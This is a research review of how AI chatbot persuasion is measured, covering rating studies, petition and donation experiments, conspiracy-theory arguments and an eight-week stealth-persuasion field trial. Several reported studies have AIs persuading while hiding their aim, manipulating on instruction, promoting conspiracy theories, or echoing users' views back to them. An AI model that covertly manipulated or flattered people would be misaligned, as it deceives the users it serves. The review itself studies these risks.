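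That second ranking doesn't measure how well the models persuaded an audience either. A debater lost by conceding or withdrawing its opening claim, and each model judged its own case. A model that rarely conceded could therefore rank highly without arguing well. Nobody asked the online workers what they thought about government intervention before and after reading. The study shows that sounding persuasive differs from winning under formal rules, but not which of them, if either, is associated with changing people's minds.

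### Whether ratings predict change

Public health researchers have argued for years about whether ratings of persuasiveness predict measured change, because campaigns often use these ratings to choose between advertisements. *Development and validation of the Alcohol Message Perceived Effectiveness Scale* describes the debate as ongoing.

The best-known evidence in favour is Dillard, Weber and Vail's meta-analysis of 40 results, *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages* (2007). After correction for unreliable measurement, the correlation between how effective people found a message and their attitude was 0.41. The observed correlations were lower. If both measures had a reliability of 0.8, for example, the observed correlation would be 0.41 × 0.8 = 0.33.

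*Does perceived message effectiveness cause persuasion or vice versa?* (Dillard and colleagues, 2007) reports five studies, each with between 119 and 237 people. The results favoured the view that finding a message effective leads to persuasion, rather than the reverse. Four of the studies relied on statistical models of correlations, which can't rule out that something else, such as existing sympathy with the message, causes both.

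But a correlation across people can't tell a developer which message to choose. An invented example with two chatbots and three people each shows why:

| | Ratings of persuasiveness | Attitude shifts, in points | Average rating | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 5, 6, 7 | 2, 6, 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Chatbot B | 4, 5, 6 | 4, 8, 12 | 5 | 8 |

Across all six people, the correlation between rating and shift is 0.66, and within each group, people who gave higher ratings always shifted more. Yet anyone choosing by average rating would pick chatbot A, even though chatbot B is more persuasive.

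Ratings of persuasiveness depend partly on the rater's existing attitudes and intentions. A smoker who already plans to quit may find an anti-smoking advertisement convincing and then quit, while a committed smoker dismisses it and keeps smoking. Ratings would then correlate with quitting even if the advertisement affected neither smoker.

The communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe tested whether ratings of persuasiveness can identify the more effective of two messages. In his 2018 review of 151 pairs of messages, the higher-rated message was also the more effective one in 58% of cases, which was not significantly better than chance. The margin of error is about 8 points, so the true figure could be anywhere from 50% to 66%. Across 35 studies that allowed messages to be ranked, the average correlation between the ranking by rating and the ranking by effectiveness was −0.05.

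O'Keefe's results are better evidence on this point than the correlation of 0.41, because they compare one message with another. But they mostly concern advertisements and other fixed messages, and a conversation gives people more time to notice whether their view is changing.

### Ratings and change in conversations with chatbots

Some people distinguish between finding an argument good and being persuaded by it. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) tested a chatbot that adapted its arguments to the user's physiological signals. One participant said it hadn't changed their mind because they already had a very strong opinion, but added, "I actually thought the points it made were quite valid." A high rating from this person would be sincere but misleading as a measure of change. On average, though, ratings and measured change agreed in this study. Before participants learned about the sensing, they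 rated the adaptive chatbot as more persuasive than the ordinary one, and it was also associated with more immediate movement towards the chatbot's side.

In other studies, ratings of persuasiveness did not match measured change. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) compared a chatbot designed to shift moral judgements with a control chatbot. Only the first changed people's values, but the 53 participants rated the two about equally convincing. The researchers took this as a sign that people were unaware of the influence. With so few participants, however, the study could easily have missed a difference in ratings of a quarter of a standard deviation.

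Trust ratings can even be lowest for the chatbot that changes the most opinions. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 59% of people changed their opinion after talking to a chatbot that opposed them, compared with 33% for one that agreed with them and 31% for a balanced one. People trusted the opposing chatbot least, so developers who chose the most trusted chatbot would not have got the most opinion change. The comparison doesn't show that distrust helps persuasion, because a chatbot that agrees with someone gives them little reason to change.

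*Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed comparison. The researchers asked 266 Americans for their opinion on one of 50 controversial topics, such as whether schools should require community service. Some then read a statement against their view, and the others debated GPT-4o, which began on the opposing side. During the chat, people could mark individual messages as persuasive. Another model, GPT-4.1, labelled the strategy in each message and whether the person's next message showed a change of stance.

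| Strategy in GPT-4o's message | Marked persuasive | Followed by a change of stance |
|---|---|---|
| Personal story | 50%, the highest | Below the highest |
| Question about sources or organisations | Below the highest | 83%, the highest |
| Logical argument | 34% | 50% |
| Question about the topic | 31% | 45% |

The strategy people most often called persuasive was not the one that most often preceded a measured change. One reason may be that a question doesn't look like persuasion. In one debate about checking ages online, GPT-4o asked what a person would want from an independent age-checking organisation. The person described a suitable one and became more favourable to the idea. The person had supplied the argument, so GPT-4o's message contained little to rate as persuasive.

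People may also call a message persuasive because it agrees with them. GPT-4o moved far towards participants' views during the debates, and its "personal stories" were often the participants' own experiences repeated back. One participant marked such a message as persuasive and then restated their original opinion more firmly.

The table shows correlations between messages and what followed, but it doesn't establish that any strategy had an effect. Its percentages cover only the 73 people who reported a different opinion at the end, so they can't show what distinguishes messages that work from messages that fail. Some strategies were rare in this group, and if one appeared in only 12 messages, a rate of 83% would have a margin of error of about 21 points. GPT-4o also chose its strategies in response to what people wrote, and someone who was already wavering may have prompted different questions.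 Over the whole experiment, people who debated GPT-4o did not change their answers significantly more than people who only read a statement.

### GDP-Zero's user survey

Yu and colleagues asked people who had talked to their fundraising chatbot how convincing it was and how likely they were to donate. They compared GDP-Zero, which plans ahead, with ChatGPT choosing its own strategy and with RAP, an earlier system that follows rules written by experts.

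| | RAP (36 people) | ChatGPT (35) | GDP-Zero (40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of donating, 0 to 1 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| The chatbot was convincing, 1 to 5 | 4.11 | 4.10 | 4.38 |
| It increased my intention to donate, 1 to 5 | 4.08 | 3.77 | 4.30 |

Yu and colleagues report that GDP-Zero's lead was statistically significant for the two ratings (p < 0.01), but not for the probability of donating. Judged by the ratings alone, GDP-Zero would look clearly better at raising money, but the answers about donating don't establish that it is.

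GDP-Zero's lead over ChatGPT in the probability of donating was 6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 17, so the true difference could be anywhere from an 11-point deficit to a 23-point lead. Reliably detecting a real 6-point difference would take about 600 people per chatbot. The result for "convincing" was reported as significant, but a standard test using the published averages and standard deviations gives a p-value of about 0.08, so the significance may depend on how the researchers ran their test.

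The last row is also a rating, although it resembles a measure of change. Nobody asked participants before the conversation how likely they were to donate, so they had to judge the chatbot's influence from memory. Someone who already intended to donate could easily credit a pleasant chatbot for that intention.

The survey also covers only about half of those who began. Of 216 people, 74 never finished it, and the researchers removed 31 more for failing a check or writing too little. GDP-Zero needed about 35 seconds to plan each reply. If the wait drove away impatient people, those who stayed to rate it may have been unusually favourable towards it. Publishing the number who left each chatbot would show how serious this problem is.

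### Using ratings to screen messages

Ratings are most useful for finding faults. If several readers call a fundraising chatbot pushy, as Nozue and colleagues' annotators did, a developer can fix that without an experiment. Ratings also suit questions about perception, such as whether people notice that a chatbot is manipulating them. In Yu and colleagues' survey, people found GDP-Zero less manipulative than ChatGPT, which is useful to know regardless of GDP-Zero's effect on donations.

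Ratings help little in choosing the more persuasive of two messages. Suppose one message moves people 2 points further than the other. Compared with always using the worse message, picking at random gains 1 point on average, and always picking the better one gains 2. Picking by ratings that are right 58% of the time gains 0.58 × 2 = 1.16 points on average, so it captures only 16% of the possible improvement over chance.

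Measuring attitudes or intentions is a better way to screen messages than asking people to rate their persuasiveness, even when the final goal is behaviour. In *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* (2021), O'Keefe compared attitudes, intentions and behaviour across 317 studies and found that the relative effectiveness of messages was very similar on all three. The British petition experiments found no such match between chatbots' effects on attitudes and on signing, so developers can't assume that the pattern holds for conversations.

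Training a chatbot to earn high ratings is riskier than using ratings for screening, because training would reward it for sounding persuasive. Robinson and colleagues' debates hint at this risk. When GPT-4o worked as a team of specialised agents with a library of arguments, it rose from third to first in the raters' ranking but fell from fourth to thirteenth under the formal rules.

To find out whether ratings can substitute for measuring change, researchers would need to test many chatbots in both ways. One group of people would talk to one of these chatbots or to a neutral one, then report their attitudes. A separate group would rate the transcripts, so that rating a chatbot could not affect anyone's reported attitudes. The researchers would then correlate the chatbots' average ratings with their persuasive effects. With only five chatbots, even a correlation of 0.8 could be due to chance,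 but with 30, a correlation of 0.4 would be statistically significant.

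## From stated attitudes and intentions to action

In the 2019 fundraising study, the amount persuadees promised in the chat often differed from the amount they then entered in the private donation box. Wang and colleagues compared the two amounts for the 236 persuadees who had agreed to donate in the annotated dialogues. In private, 88 of them gave nothing, 22 gave less than they had promised, and seven gave more. If the comparison covers all 236, the other 119, about half, gave exactly what they had promised. The counts are safer to use than the percentages printed beside the first two, 43% and 11%, which fit a total of about 205 instead, perhaps because the researchers dropped people who took part more than once.

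The success rate depends heavily on whether promises or donations are counted. People promised to donate in 236 of 300 dialogues, or 79%, but 88 of them gave nothing. Counting donations instead gives a rate of 49%, or higher if anyone donated without having agreed to. A model judge that reads only the conversation, like the one Nozue and colleagues used, cannot detect this difference.

Some of the 88 may never have meant to give. The task encouraged pairs to keep talking until they reached an agreement, so saying yes was one way to finish without refusing someone directly. Others may have meant to give but changed their minds when they had to type an amount. Asking people privately, between the chat and the donation box, whether they intended to give would separate the two groups. More agreeable people seemed more likely to keep their promises, but the result was not statistically significant.

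### How much behaviour follows intention

Psychologists call the failure to act on a sincere plan the intention–behaviour gap. Sheeran and Webb (2016), in *The Intention–Behavior Gap*, attribute most of it to "inclined abstainers", who intend to act but don't, and much less to people who act despite intending not to.

Intentions still predict behaviour fairly well. Sheeran and Webb cite an average correlation of 0.53 from 422 studies, so intentions account for about 28% of the variation in behaviour (0.53²). For exercise, *Inconsistency between words and deeds* (Yang, Li and Liu, 2025) reports a correlation of 0.41 across 92 studies, which corresponds to about 17% of the variation.

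A persuader can't infer from these correlations what will happen if someone's intention becomes stronger, because a regular runner, for example, intends to run but may run out of habit. *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) addresses this by combining 47 experiments that randomly assigned people to a treatment or a control group, strengthened the treatment group's intentions, and then measured behaviour. The average effect was 0.66 standard deviations on intention and 0.36 on behaviour. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the treatment group scored higher than about 75% of the control group on intention, but higher than only about 64% on behaviour.

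Halving an effect on intention is not a reliable way to estimate the effect on behaviour. The meta-analysis included only experiments in which intention had risen significantly, which favours experiments where chance inflated the measured rise. A treatment can also affect behaviour directly, for example by reminding people to act.

The gap also depends on the action. Sheeran and Webb describe an experiment in which 8% of participants forgot an intended action after a five-second delay, and 24% forgot when their attention was divided. Forgetting can't explain the broken promises in the fundraising study, because the donation box appeared straight after the chat. Social pressure may explain them better, since Sheeran and Webb also report that intentions based on people's own view of an action predict behaviour better than intentions based on social pressure. A chatbot that presses people hard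 to agree could therefore increase promises to donate much more than actual donations.

### Petitions that people could sign

In their British petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave people something to do at once instead of relying on promises to act later. The first experiment, in September 2025, had 8,000 participants, and the second, in March 2026, had 9,950. Some people took part in both, so the total was 14,779 different people.

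The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear weapons, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. Participants rated their support for the petition and for the organisation behind it on seven-point scales, then chatted with an AI for about seven minutes on average. The researchers instructed the AI to get them to sign without revealing that aim. About a fifth of participants, the control group, instead discussed fluoride, recycling, antibiotics or artificial sweeteners with an AI.

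Everyone then had the chance to sign. A signature counted only if the person completed every step:

1. say that they wished to sign
2. go to a separate signing page
3. enter their first name, last name and email address
4. agree to receive emails from the organisation
5. click the button to sign.

The table shows the effects compared with the control group.

| Outcome | First experiment | Second experiment |
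|---|---|---|
| Signed the petition | +12.8 percentage points | +19.7 percentage points |
| Share of own bonus donated | +4.9 percentage points (about 8p) | Not measured |
| Directed charity money to the petition's organisation | +11.3 percentage points | +6.1 percentage points |
| Clicks in a dull task that raised money, out of 100 | +2.3 | Not measured |
| Support for the petition | +0.20 standard deviations with an information prompt, +0.07 with randomly chosen prompts | +0.15 standard deviations |

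The effect on clicking is the weakest result in the table because it is no longer significant when the child poverty petition is excluded. The evidence for effects on signing and donating is much stronger.

The effects on attitudes were small by comparison. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome can't exceed 50 percentage points, so a rise of 19.7 points in signing is at least 0.39 standard deviations, more than twice the effect on support. In Webb and Sheeran, by contrast, behaviour changed less than intention. But the AI was asking for a signature, which people could give within minutes and with no drawback except some emails. Many may already have supported the cause and needed only a request to sign.

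Some participants may also have signed because the request seemed to be part of a paid task. Their signatures were still real and reached the organisations, but would be poor evidence that the participants cared more about the cause than before.

### Effects on attitudes and effects on signing

The correlation between these two effects was near zero in both experiments, at 0.05 across 15 versions of the AI in the first (five models, each with three kinds of persuasive prompt) and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that findings about attitudes may generalise poorly to behaviour.

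A 95% confidence interval shows how imprecise correlations from so few versions are. The usual way to find one is to convert the correlation *r* to a value *z*, add and subtract a margin that depends on the number of versions *n*, and convert the two limits back:

*z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*) ÷ (1 − *r*))

margin = 1.96 ÷ √(*n* − 3)

This gives an interval of −0.47 to 0.55 for the first experiment and −0.60 to 0.79 for the second. If both experiments estimate the same correlation, combining them gives about 0.09, with an interval of −0.37 to 0.51. The data rule out a near-perfect correlation between the two effects, but are consistent with a moderate positive correlation, which would be useful to a developer, or a moderate negative one.

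Noise in the estimates can also hide a relationship. Each version in the first experiment had only about 430 participants, so its effect on signing has a standard error of up to 2.4 points. If the versions' true effects on signing had a standard deviation of 1.5 points and correlated perfectly with their effects on attitudes, the observed correlation would still be only about 0.5.

The second experiment is less open to this objection because it had about 1,000 people per strategy. Its effects on signing ranged only from 16.2 to 23.7 points, but a statistical test showed that the strategies did differ (p = 0.002). The test result implies that roughly two thirds of the variation between strategies was real rather than noise, so a true correlation of 0.8 would have shrunk only to about 0.66. The experiment's main weakness is that it compared only eight strategies.

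#### Learning and information

A second set of correlations supports the researchers' conclusion more strongly. After the conversation, participants rated how much they had learned from it. Versions with higher ratings also changed attitudes more, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.85 in the two experiments, but the correlations between these ratings and signing were −0.15 and −0.16. With 15 versions, the gap between 0.87 and −0.15 is much too large to be due to chance.

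The strong correlations show that 15 or even eight versions are enough to detect a close relationship, and that the effects on attitudes were not mostly noise. They don't show whether the effects on signing were mostly noise. In the second experiment, the effects on signing also varied much less than the effects on support for the petition, which makes it harder to find what predicts them. The largest effect on signing was only about 1.5 times the smallest, while the largest effect on support was about 12 times the smallest (0.25 against 0.02 standard deviations).

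The experiments also tested the effect of information directly by instructing some versions to give people facts and evidence about the issue. In the first experiment, this instruction nearly tripled the effect on support compared with random prompts, but signing rose by about 12 points with it and 13 points without it. In the second, the same instruction was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for signing, at about 4 points below the average of the other seven. The margin of error on that gap is about 3 points, so information may have been slightly less effective than the other strategies at getting people to sign.

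Hackenburg and colleagues found that information had no advantage over other ways of asking for a signature, but people who heard facts about the issue were still 16.2 percentage points more likely to sign than people who chatted about something else. The paper's claim that information drives attitudes but not behaviour is therefore too strong.

A developer who chose a strategy by its effect on attitudes would have done modestly worse. The information strategy would have gained 16.2 points, compared with an average of 19.7 for a strategy picked at random and 23.7 for the best strategy, which let the AI combine all the techniques.

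By contrast, O'Keefe's *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* found that messages differ in persuasiveness by similar amounts whether the outcome is attitudes or behaviour. The review covers 22 ways of varying a message, which makes its evidence much broader than a comparison of 23 versions of a chatbot. But it compares fixed messages, not requests that an AI can adapt to each person. The two results also conflict less than they seem to, because the intervals for the petition experiments extend well above zero.

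### Supporters who sign and opponents who soften

The correlation of 0.05 is across versions, not individuals, so it doesn't show that a person's attitude is unrelated to whether they sign.

Hackenburg and colleagues separated people who already supported the petition, with an initial rating above 5 out of 7, from everyone else. The AI changed attitudes mainly among people who were not yet supporters, but it increased signing mainly among existing supporters. The analysis was exploratory, though a further check suggested that supporters' lack of room to move up the scale did not explain this pattern.

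So a favourable attitude may matter a great deal for signing, as a starting condition. An invented example shows how this can produce no correlation, or even a negative one, across versions. Two chatbots each talk to 50 supporters and 50 others:

| | Average change among the 50 others, in scale points | Extra signatures from the 50 supporters | Average attitude effect, all 100 | Effect on signing, all 100 |
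|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 1.0 | 10 | 0.5 | 10 percentage points |
| Chatbot B | 0.2 | 12 | 0.1 | 12 percentage points |

Chatbot A is much better at changing minds but slightly worse at collecting signatures, because the people it persuades are different from the people who sign. Political campaigners similarly distinguish persuading opponents from mobilising supporters. An experiment that measures only attitudes would miss most of a chatbot's effect on people who already agree with it.

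People whose attitudes chatbot A softened might also sign a petition later. Hackenburg and colleagues measured signing right after the conversation, so their experiments can't show whether a change in attitude leads to action months later.

### Donations to canvassers and to an AI

The donation experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues compared two very different persuaders, human canvassers and Claude Opus 4.6, instead of versions of one AI. The 18 canvassers came from AppcoUK, a fundraising company that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. They earned £140 an hour and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Claude had instructions to use facts about what a single donation achieves, an approach that had also led more people to sign in the petition experiments.

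Claude's lead of 14.7 pence came partly from larger gifts, since its donors gave 12.9 pence more on average than the canvassers' donors. AI had also changed attitudes to policies by 5.9 points more than canvassers from the same company did. Large differences between persuaders may therefore carry over from attitudes to action even when small differences between prompts do not. But this is only one comparison, and the two experiments used different subjects and instructions for the AI.

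The experiment provides less evidence about why people gave. Participants rated their partner on seven techniques, such as stirring emotions or helping them plan how to give, and Claude scored higher on all seven. Its lead was largest for planning, although it was instructed to give facts about impact. As the researchers point out, people who felt convinced may simply have rated their partner highly on every technique.

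About four and a half months later, the researchers offered participants a new £1 bonus and another chance to donate. Neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on these donations. Claude's lead was 1.4 pence (95% confidence interval −2.2 to 5.0).

This doesn't show that effects on donations fade faster than effects on attitudes. In the attitude experiments, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, so about 15% remained. If Claude's lead in donations had shrunk to the same share, it would have been about 2 pence, well inside the interval. When an attitude returns to where it started, little of the persuasion is left, but the charity keeps the money from the first donation even if the effect on later donations fades.

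### Beliefs and money in other decisions

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured both beliefs and actions on a wider range of topics. For *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), they ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants chatted with Gemini 3 Pro about a public policy, two investment funds or two food supplements, while a control group read cards that also favoured one side. Everyone then had two chances to act, one free (such as signing a petition or asking to see an adviser) and one that meant giving up or risking bonus money.

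The table shows odds ratios for an AI instructed to manipulate. The odds of an outcome are the share of people who show it divided by the share who don't, and an odds ratio of 1 means no difference from the control group.

| Subject | Stronger belief | Action without payment | Action with money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 1.46 | 1.34 | 1.25 |
| Finance | 4.76 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Health | 1.04 | 1.07 | 1.16 |

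In finance, the effect on belief was very large, but the effect on investment was much smaller. If 20% of the control group had invested their bonus, an odds ratio of 1.52 would raise this to about 28%, whereas an odds ratio of 4.76 would raise it to 54%. In health, the manipulative AI led more people to switch which supplement they preferred, but Akbulut and colleagues found no significant effect on either action.

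The actions in finance and health don't show whether people did what the AI argued for. Someone who resisted the AI and invested in the fund it had argued against still counted as acting. These outcomes measure how willing people were to back their final choice, so a low ratio doesn't necessarily mean the AI failed to influence that choice.

A conversation can change what people think of their partner without having any other effect that researchers can detect. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), participants decided on a real donation after talking to an AI adviser, a human adviser or nobody. They judged the AI more convincing than the human, but donations did not differ between the three groups. This result may differ from that of the canvasser experiment because the partners were advisers, not fundraisers. If an adviser encourages some people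 to give and others to keep their money, the average donation can stay the same even though individual decisions change.

### Believing a conspiracy theory and posting about it

Some actions are too harmful for researchers to invite. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) wanted to know whether people who come to believe a conspiracy theory also spread it, but did not want anyone to publish a post about one. In their fourth study, 1,272 Americans wrote a social media post about a theory they were unsure of and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to share it. They did this before and after talking to an AI that argued for or against the theory.

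The main measure combines the post's position, from 0 (against the theory) to 100 (for it), with the stated likelihood of sharing:

score = (position − 50) × likelihood ÷ 100

Five language models rated each post's position, and the researchers used the median rating. The score estimates what other people would be likely to see. If someone's post moves from 60 to 80 while the likelihood of sharing it falls from 40 to 15, the score rises only from 4 to 4.5, even though the person now writes as a believer.

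Beliefs moved about equally in both directions. With Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4, the average shift was about 20 points whether the AI argued for the theory or against it. (GPT-5.2 mostly refused to argue for the theories.) Posts did not follow the same pattern:

- After an AI argued against a theory, the share of people likely to share a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share likely to post against it rose by 22.2.
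- After Claude, Grok or Gemini argued for a theory, the share likely to post in support rose by 8.8, 8.5 and 4.1 points, and none of these rises was statistically significant.

Unlike the petition experiments, this study also reports the correlation between individuals' changes in belief and their changes in sharing. It was 0.41 among people who heard arguments for the theory and 0.34 among those who heard arguments against it. People whose beliefs changed more tended to change their posts more, but most of the variation in sharing had other sources.

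Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public, since sharing something false can damage their reputation. They argue that a wish to please the researchers can't explain the result, because it would have affected beliefs and posts equally. That assumption is doubtful, because telling a researcher that you would publicly promote a conspiracy theory may be more embarrassing than admitting that you now find it plausible.

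The study also had no group that discussed something neutral. If people are less keen to share a second post, support for the theories would fall in both groups, which would exaggerate the effect of arguing against a theory and hide the effect of arguing for it. But this reluctance could not produce the 22-point rise in posts against the theories, so at least part of the difference is probably real. The study still measured only intentions, because nobody posted anything.

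### Choosing an outcome

An action isn't automatically a better measure than an attitude. Someone can sign a petition to be polite, and someone else can change their mind completely and have no money to give. The right outcome depends on what the researchers want to know:

| Question | Suitable outcome | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Do people come to agree with a claim or policy? | Agreement afterwards, compared with a neutral chat | Action by people who already agreed |
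| Does the chatbot raise money? | Average gift, counting non-donors as zero | Changes in opinion among people who don't give |
| Does it mobilise supporters? | Completed signatures, reported separately for supporters and others | Opponents who soften but don't sign |
| Do promises in the chat mean anything? | Each promise beside the same person's private decision | What people would do when nobody asks |
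| Does it change what people say in public? | Published posts or, where that would do harm, a draft and the likelihood of sharing it | For drafts, the gap between stated and real sharing |
| Does it change later behaviour? | A new decision or an official record, such as voter turnout, after a delay | Small effects, unless the study is very large |

Researchers who can measure an action often also have data on the steps before it. In the petition experiments, for example, people said whether they wanted to sign before they entered their details. Reporting how many people in each group reached each step would show whether a chatbot makes more people willing to act or helps willing people finish, and how many it persuades to say yes but not to act.

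## From paid experiments to ordinary use

Researchers measured most of the effects described so far in people they paid to take part. These participants don't choose whether to have the conversation, rarely leave early, and usually hear only one side, whereas all three can vary in ordinary use.

Few people dropped out of Hackenburg and colleagues' first experiments with human persuaders, but in ordinary use people can close the chat after one message or never open it. Opposing messages can also reduce the overall effect. If both campaigns in an election reached the same voters with equally persuasive chatbots, the effects would roughly cancel out, even though each campaign's own experiment would show a gain.

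People also bring different ideas about AI to a conversation. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, draw on transcripts from an experiment in which a chatbot argued against conspiracy theories. Some participants resisted because they thought the chatbot was naive, and one told the chatbot that it believed anything written down. An average effect measured accurately among participants may therefore be wrong for a population that trusts chatbots less.

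### Reach multiplied by effect

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, divide persuasion into two steps that they take from the political scientist John Zaller. A voter must first receive a message and then accept it. Roughly:

average effect in a population = share of people reached × average effect among those reached

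If a chatbot moves the people who talk to it by 10 points, but only 2% of a population talks to it, the population moves 0.2 points on average. Paid experiments estimate how far the chatbot moves the people who talk to it, and they set the share who talk to it close to 100%.

To estimate the first factor, the researchers advertised a chatbot on Meta, which owns Facebook. One advertisement offered $1 for a conversation. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. The researchers assumed that each conversation would raise support for a policy by 5 percentage points, about the effect that remained five weeks after a chat in one of their survey experiments. The average effect among everyone who saw the advertisement would then be 0.009 × 5, or about 0.04 points.

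They also calculated the cost of each persuaded voter, by dividing the cost of a contact by its effect:

| Method | Cost per contact | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, unpaid advertisement on Meta | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Chatbot, Meta advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chatbot, paid participants on the survey site Prolific | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |
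| Video advertisement on YouTube | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |

The chatbots' lower cost depends on the researchers' assumption that chatbots would keep their whole survey effect outside a survey, while video advertisements would keep only 1% of theirs. That 1% was the lowest estimate from 12 experts, whose median was 14%. At 14%, persuading a voter by video would cost about $7, far less than by chatbot. Chen, Kalla and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbots' effect, since people recruited through Prolific engaged more with the chatbot than people recruited through Meta.

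Chatbots are also harder to scale. Showing the paid advertisement to 130 million American adults would produce an estimated 57,000 votes, while chatbot conversations with Prolific's 110,000 American users would produce only 5,500.

Better models make conversations more persuasive but don't get more people to have them. In their later survey experiments, Chen, Kalla and Le found that newer models outperformed campaign advertisements, while earlier models had only matched them. But even if a chatbot had persuaded everyone who sent it a second message, it would have persuaded fewer than 1% of the people who saw the advertisement on Meta.

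### Eight weeks with a stealth persuader

A company whose chatbot people already use doesn't need to advertise for conversations. It could slip arguments into them. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this in a field experiment with 3,160 people, whom the study randomly assigned to one of three groups:

- **Stealth persuasion:** a custom-built chatbot argued against the person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, without revealing its aim.
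- **No persuasion:** people used an unmodified chatbot.
- **Open persuasion:** people used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36. These effects are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively, on a yes-or-no question about the policy. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because chatbots cannot force people into openly persuasive conversations.

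The open conversation's 21-point effect is evidence against one explanation for the small stealth effect, that these participants, or their views on this policy, were unusually hard to move. It is slightly larger than the effects that Chen, Kalla and Le measured for four models in a survey experiment.

The estimate of 0.034 may not be statistically distinguishable from zero. If the three groups were equal in size and people's first and final attitudes correlated at 0.8, the margin of error would be about 0.05, and the range would be −0.02 to 0.09. The top of that range is only a quarter of the effect of the open conversation.

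Part of the gap could be a demand effect, because participants can guess a study's purpose more easily from an openly persuasive conversation than from eight weeks of ordinary use. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, a 2026 survey experiment with chatbots, recommends field experiments partly for this reason.

### Little exposure or weak arguments

Stealth persuasion could have failed because the policy seldom came up, or because the arguments did little when it did. The overall effect fits either explanation. Dividing it by the share of people who encountered an argument gives the average effect among them, provided the chatbot had no effect on anyone else:

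| Share of the stealth group who encountered an argument | Average effect among them, in standard deviations | Compared with the open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.034 | 9% |
| 50% | 0.068 | 19% |
| 25% | 0.136 | 38% |
| 10% | 0.34 | 94% |

Lack of exposure could explain nearly the whole gap if the policy came up for only one person in ten, but if it came up for everybody, the arguments must have been much less persuasive than the open conversation. How often it came up for each person also matters, because one passing remark in eight weeks is a very different treatment from a weekly argument.

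If exposure is rare, a chatbot that raised the policy itself might have a large effect, but if exposure is already frequent, raising it more often would probably add little.

Researchers can use chat logs to separate the explanations. They would find the people in the stealth and unmodified groups who brought up the policy at least once, then compare the two subgroups' final attitudes. Both chatbots behave the same way until the policy first comes up, so chance alone decides which one a person who raises it is using. The comparison therefore wouldn't be biased by the fact that people who discuss economic policy with a chatbot are unusual.

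Comparing only the people who raised the policy would also be more precise than dividing the overall effect by the share who raised it. If 10% of each group raised it, dividing by 0.1 would multiply the margin of error by ten, from 0.05 to 0.5, which is too wide to be useful. Comparing the roughly 105 people in each subgroup would give a margin of about 0.16.

In *Just the Facts* (2026), an experiment on conspiracy theories, an AI that supplied relevant facts and counterarguments without a persuasive aim reduced belief by 11.6 points, not detectably less than one instructed to persuade. This makes it less likely that stealth persuasion failed simply because the chatbot hid its aim. Halving the length of the AI's replies, from about 1,200 words per conversation to 600, did not detectably weaken the effect either. But each conversation was entirely about one theory, whereas a stealth argument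 may take up two sentences in an answer about something else.

Fading can explain only part of the gap between the effects of the stealth arguments and the open conversation. Arguments spread evenly over eight weeks would be four weeks old on average by the end, while the open conversation came last. In the first survey experiment by Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 57% of a chatbot's effect remained after five weeks. A similar loss would roughly halve the effect of the stealth arguments, but the open conversation's effect was about ten times larger.

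### Influence without instructions to persuade

Most chatbots are not instructed to change anyone's politics, but they may do so anyway, as GPT-4o did in Frantzi and colleagues' conversations about feminism. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) examined whether this influence resembles that of a deliberative poll. In such a poll, a random sample of citizens answers policy questions, reads balanced briefings, discusses the issues in small groups, questions experts and then answers the same questions again.

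The researchers took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls, on subjects such as taxes, voting, energy and chatbots. They recruited 4,088 Americans and assigned each person one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three quarters discussed a set of proposals with the model as a "discussion partner", and the rest talked to it about travel. For each proposal, the researchers compared the average change in opinion after the chats with the change in the earlier poll.

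Proposals that gained support in the polls also tended to gain it after the chats. The association was statistically significant for the political proposals (p = 0.02) and the chatbot proposals (p = 0.01). The travel group showed no such pattern, but it was only a third as large, so the same association would have been harder to detect.

Hewitt and colleagues interpret the match as a sign that the models' influence is broadly desirable, since deliberation is a widely accepted way to change minds. Their other results support a more cautious reading, in which the averages could have moved in the same direction for different reasons. The polls narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a 0–10 scale, while the chats left it almost unchanged (+0.03). Opinions also became slightly more spread out after the chats, though not significantly more than in the travel group.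 The researchers suggest that chatbots may be more likely than other citizens to tell people what they want to hear.

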